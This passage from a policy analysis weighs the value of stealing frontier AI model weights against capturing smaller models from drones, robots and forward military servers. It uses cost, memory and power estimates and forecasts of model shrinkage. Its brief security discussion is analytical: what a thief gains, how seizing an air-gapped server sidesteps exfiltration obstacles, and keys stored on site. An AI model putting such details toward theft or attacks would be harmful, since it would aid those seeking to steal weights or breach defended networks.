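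Progress also comes in jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the next model tested succeeded in every run it completed. A model stolen just after such a jump could do things that open-weight models couldn't do until they made the same jump. AISI says the gap it measured doesn't predict when that will happen.

#### Attackers who don't need frontier models

Many attackers seem to do well enough without stolen frontier weights. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen such a rise since September, driven largely by freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access. The agency said none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

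AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who only needs to find companies with old software and weak passwords would probably choose the cheapest model, even if stolen frontier weights were free.

Criminals like these may therefore gain little or nothing extra from stealing frontier weights. A state that wants to enter a well-defended network gains more, since that is the kind of task where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded and the older model did not.

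#### Damage done in the meantime

The benefits of a lead can continue after the lead ends. If a thief uses a stolen model to copy a government's files in the first month, the thief still has the files after everyone else catches up. A drone countermeasure, by contrast, protects vehicles only while it works, though saving vehicles during that time still has value.

Theft would also give defenders less time to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before anyone can use similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders seem to be using this time. According to Martin, by September 2026 software makers had issued patches at record rates since a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and attacks had not yet risen comparably. If a hostile state stole the best model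 on the day of its release, defenders would have no head start against that state.

One objection is that theft will matter less as China catches up. Thiergart answers that two countries in a close race would have more reason to sabotage each other's models, particularly once AI does much of the research and a delay of weeks might decide the outcome. This is a good argument for securing the data centres, but it doesn't make a stolen copy more valuable to a country that already has an equally good model. Thiergart also answers that other capable states would still want to attack. That applies better to theft, because a state with no frontier model of its own would gain the most from stealing one.

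The published gaps also compare released models. A thief inside a developer's network could take a model before its release, so the thief's lead would include the time the developer spent testing the model and using it internally. If the thief kept its access, it could also take each successor and keep its advantage until the developer found the intrusion, however quickly open models improved.

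## Forecasts of larger models on devices and at forward sites

A captured drone is a poor source of general AI ability today because its model does only one job. That would change if armies put general-purpose models on board. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, forecasts that it will be at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model as capable as today's frontier models. The forecast assumes that the current limits of drone hardware remain and that models of equal ability keep getting smaller.

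The forecast covers only what a drone could physically carry. GovAI finds that general-purpose AI is still less capable and slower than human drone operators. Small models react quickly but can't handle many complex decisions. Large models can reason about a complicated scene, but they are too slow for many drone tasks, and nobody has shown that they are reliable when conditions change.

A drone could connect by radio to a large model running elsewhere, but an enemy can jam or exploit the link. GovAI expects armies to use both remote and onboard models. It expects the most capable autonomy to come first from remote computers and a few large, expensive machines, while cheap mass-produced drones would be less capable.

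When a drone depends on a link to a computer, that computer is also worth seizing. Moving it closer to the front makes the link harder to jam, but an enemy can then reach the computer more easily.

### Weights, bits and memory

The memory a model needs depends on how many weights it has and how precisely the maker stores each one:

*memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

The table gives typical sizes for the detector and the robot model rather than the sizes of particular products. The last two rows use sizes listed by Epoch AI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, stands in for a frontier-scale model, though OpenAI has never published its size.

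| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Smallest Jetson Orin module for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector | 10 million | 20 MB | 10 MB | 5 MB | 4 GB |
| Robot or driving model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | 8 GB |
| gpt-oss-20B, open-weight language model | 22 billion | 44 GB | 22 GB | 11 GB | 16 GB |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | 3,600 GB | 1,800 GB | 900 GB | None |

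These figures are minimums because a running model also needs working memory. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B may need more than 500 megabytes, which is about what the formula gives for the weights alone.

A computer can run a model that is larger than its memory. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, July 2026) described software that ran a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 gigabytes of memory, but slowly. The rest of the model still has to be stored somewhere, and the drive in a Russian V2U holds only 128 gigabytes.

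Power is an even harder limit. By the earlier estimate, a model with a trillion weights needs 16 data-centre chips. At 300 watts each, the chips would use 2,400 watt-hours in a half-hour flight. *Cloud to Edge* lists drone batteries at 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram, so the batteries for the chips alone would weigh 9 to 27 kilograms, more than an attack drone that costs a few hundred dollars can carry.

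### How fast models shrink

GovAI's forecast therefore depends on small models catching up with large ones. An 8-gigabyte Jetson with 6 gigabytes free could hold about 12 billion weights at 4 bits each. To match a model with 1.8 trillion weights, developers would have to get the same performance from a model 1/150 the size.

Developers have achieved something close to this reduction in model size before. In June 2024 Google released Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. In Epoch AI's data, it scored slightly higher than the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and in LMArena, where people vote on which model's answer they prefer. Gemma 2 had about one sixty-seventh as many weights as GPT-4. At that pace, a 150-fold reduction would take about 14 months. At half that pace it would take about 29 months, which is still within GovAI's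 range.

But GPT-4 was probably easier to shrink than today's models, which already use many of the improvements developers have found since. The lag also depends heavily on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA, a level frontier models had reached about 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, it scored 52%, which frontier models had passed at least 17 months earlier.

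Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models for a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It warned that the gap may be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts more cautiously that a card with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already behind the frontier when Osman made this prediction. A 32-gigabyte card uses several times as much power as a large Jetson, so drones should be able to run such models later than desktop computers.

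One to three years looks reasonable for ability on written tests. It looks optimistic for the ability to fight.

### From fitting to flying

Small models are already close to large ones at some tasks, including making decisions about drone missions. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, a model with 4 billion weights scored only about six points below the best large model, which has 235 billion. The small model narrowly beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used multiple-choice questions, such as whether a drone low on battery should continue its search, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some had been in the models' training data.

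The models were harder to get working on a small board with about 5.25 gigabytes of usable memory. Some of them used operations that the board's software didn't support, and converting a model could change its answers. The only decision model that answered questions on the board gave different probabilities from the original.

Language models on this board were also slow, taking roughly 4 to 17 seconds per question. At the Swedish drone's speed of 20 metres a second, a drone would fly 80 to 340 metres while waiting for an answer, compared with 60 centimetres while waiting for a detector's result. That delay may be acceptable for deciding whether to return to base, but not for following a truck.

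Large models are getting better at flying drones. Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reports that in September GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass a drone benchmark from Andon Labs. GovAI's judgment that general-purpose models lack this ability may therefore become outdated sooner than its judgment about their size. However, GPT-6 Astra runs in a data centre, so this result is weak evidence of what a drone could do without a link to one.

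Armies may also be slow to trust such models. Steckler (2026), a GovAI researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that trust will determine how widely the US military uses AI, and warns against cutting the Pentagon's capacity to test it. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a research roadmap for drones, sets a goal of having software by 2035 that can check a running neural network for dangerous behaviour within 10 milliseconds. The goal covers networks of up to 100,000 weights, and a 7-billion-weight model is 70,000 times that size.

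An army under pressure might not wait for that. Russia has already sent autonomous drones into a city, and GovAI expects armies to field less reliable systems, especially where no civilians or friendly troops are present.

A cheaper option is to keep the large model off the drone. An army could have a frontier model write the drone's software, as in Anthropic's simulated flights, and put only a small tracker on the drone itself. This may remain the sensible design for a drone that flies once and explodes, even after larger models fit on board.

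### Robots and cars

Robots and cars can carry heavier computers and bigger batteries than small drones, so general-purpose models are reaching them sooner. Figure AI, a US robot maker, announced in February 2025 that its Helix model ran entirely on its humanoid robot's own chips. In Helix, a language and vision model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the instruction, and a much smaller network moves the body.

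"General-purpose" describes a narrower range of abilities in a robot model than in a frontier language model. One robot model can fold a shirt or put bread in a basket on request, without a new program for each task. But it can't break into a computer network, so a stolen copy is not a substitute for stolen frontier weights.

Many of these models have free equivalents. The weights of OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5 are public. In January 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 1, a driving model with about 10 billion parameters, which it intends mainly for training smaller models that run in the vehicle. The weights of Helix and of Tesla's driving networks are private.

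Someone who extracts a private robot model gains whatever it does better than these. That could be worth a lot to a rival manufacturer, because data on robots handling real objects is scarce and expensive to collect. But the rival would have to adapt the model to a different robot body, and could buy the robot instead of capturing one.

Public models also help people building countermeasures. As the OpenVLA tests suggested, if a maker adapts a public model for a military robot, an opponent may be able to fool the robot without capturing one.

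Larger models are harder for their owners to replace. Over an assumed link of one megabit a second, sending a 5-megabyte detector to a drone takes 40 seconds, while sending a 3.5-gigabyte model takes nearly eight hours. The owner could send only a small set of changed weights, but that might leave a captor's countermeasures working. A captured general-purpose model could therefore have a longer useful life *T* than a captured detector.

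### Free equivalents and military data

If a developer releases a new frontier model in December 2026, a free equivalent would appear around April 2027, since open-weight models have lagged by four months on average this year. On GovAI's forecast, most drones could carry a model of that ability between December 2027 and December 2029 at the earliest. By then, an equivalent of any such model recovered from a wrecked drone would have been free for 8 to 32 months.

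A captured model would still be worth having for its small size if the free equivalent is too large to run on a drone. But much of the evidence that models are shrinking comes from open-weight models, so if the trend continues, small free versions should become available at about the same time as small private ones.

This would change if a frontier company made a small model for the military. GovAI recommends that US companies consider doing so, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the US military might otherwise have to choose between those and weaker American ones. The recommendation makes sense for the military that gets the model, but following it would also put a frontier company's private model on machines that an enemy can capture.

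#### What military training adds

Military data could make even a model built on freely available weights worth capturing. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. With both models at their medium reasoning setting, the trained model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 on 5,000 questions about general military knowledge. So on this one subject, extra training let a model that fits on a 16-gigabyte Jetson match a frontier model about two months after OpenAI released it.

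The other results are less clear. On 446 questions for combat medics, the small model made 32% more errors at the same setting, and on 142 cyber questions it made 39% more. FitzGerald and colleagues count both as ties because the differences weren't statistically significant, but a test with 142 questions could easily miss a real difference. The researchers also work for the company that sells the model, and the test questions are secret.

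A captor could download gpt-oss-20b for free, so capturing EdgeRunner would add only the military training. Some of the data for that training came from websites that the captor may also be able to read. The captor could still learn from the model which procedures its owner teaches, and would get plain-language answers to questions about them.

Combat footage is harder to replace than manuals. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the US company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of it to train models for autonomous drones. As with detectors, a model trained on this footage would be worth most to a state without a similar archive.

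Even then, the captor might not get everything that made the model effective. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an essay in a Carnegie newsletter, argues that a drone with a language model on board is only as good as the context it receives, such as where friendly units are and what the commander wants. A militia that recovers the model can't supply this context the way an army with good satellites and intelligence can. If the essay is right, a general-purpose model would be less useful to non-state groups than a simple tracker, which needs only a camera.

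### Frontier models at military sites

Frontier models could come within an enemy's reach much sooner on servers than on drones. Governments already run them on isolated systems. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google began letting defence and intelligence users search their own text, audio and video with Gemini on computers cut off from outside networks. If no data leaves the site, a copy of the model has to run there.

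The Pentagon also uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that relying on one company's model had been a mistake. Users of the military's Maven system now have versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one falls behind or withdraws, but it may also put more companies' weights on government computers.

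Little is publicly known about how these installations protect the weights. Vincent reports that deployment methods and security levels vary between systems. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, including one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

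A classified server may also be far from the front, and one in a guarded building in Virginia is probably harder to rob than many company offices. The risk of seizure comes from sites that an enemy could overrun, and armies want more computing there. *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing* (Novelly, 2026) reports on mobile data centres intended for the front lines. *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) describes the US Marines' interest in AI tools that keep working without access to the cloud.

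A mobile data centre could hold a model hundreds of times larger than a drone can carry, but that model could be one whose weights are already public. Palantir, a US defence software company, offers government agencies Nvidia's open Nemotron models on isolated systems. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that the agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Anyone who seized such a server would gain the results of the agency's training but not a secret frontier model. GovAI thinks frontier companies may refuse to let armies run their models in combat zones because of the risk of theft.

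If a company did agree, a thief who seized the hardware would avoid two of the usual obstacles to stealing frontier weights: copying terabytes over a network unnoticed and obtaining chips that can run the model. The owner would at least know about the loss. Encryption could still protect the weights, but an isolated server has to keep its key on site, and the staff would need time to destroy the key.

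Even a small risk at each site could change the comparison with captured drones. Suppose an army has ten forward sites with frontier weights, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing a readable copy (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one loss in a year is about 18%. Combined with the 5% chance of theft in the earlier base case, that makes 22%. The break-even ratio then falls from 40 to about 9, so frontier theft would matter more if its monthly gain were more than about nine times that from a captured embedded model.

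That assumes the forward sites have the newest model. An army could send forward only models that already have free equivalents. Given the four-month average lag, its troops would be using AI a few months old. An enemy who overran the site would gain mainly the hardware and whatever the army had added.
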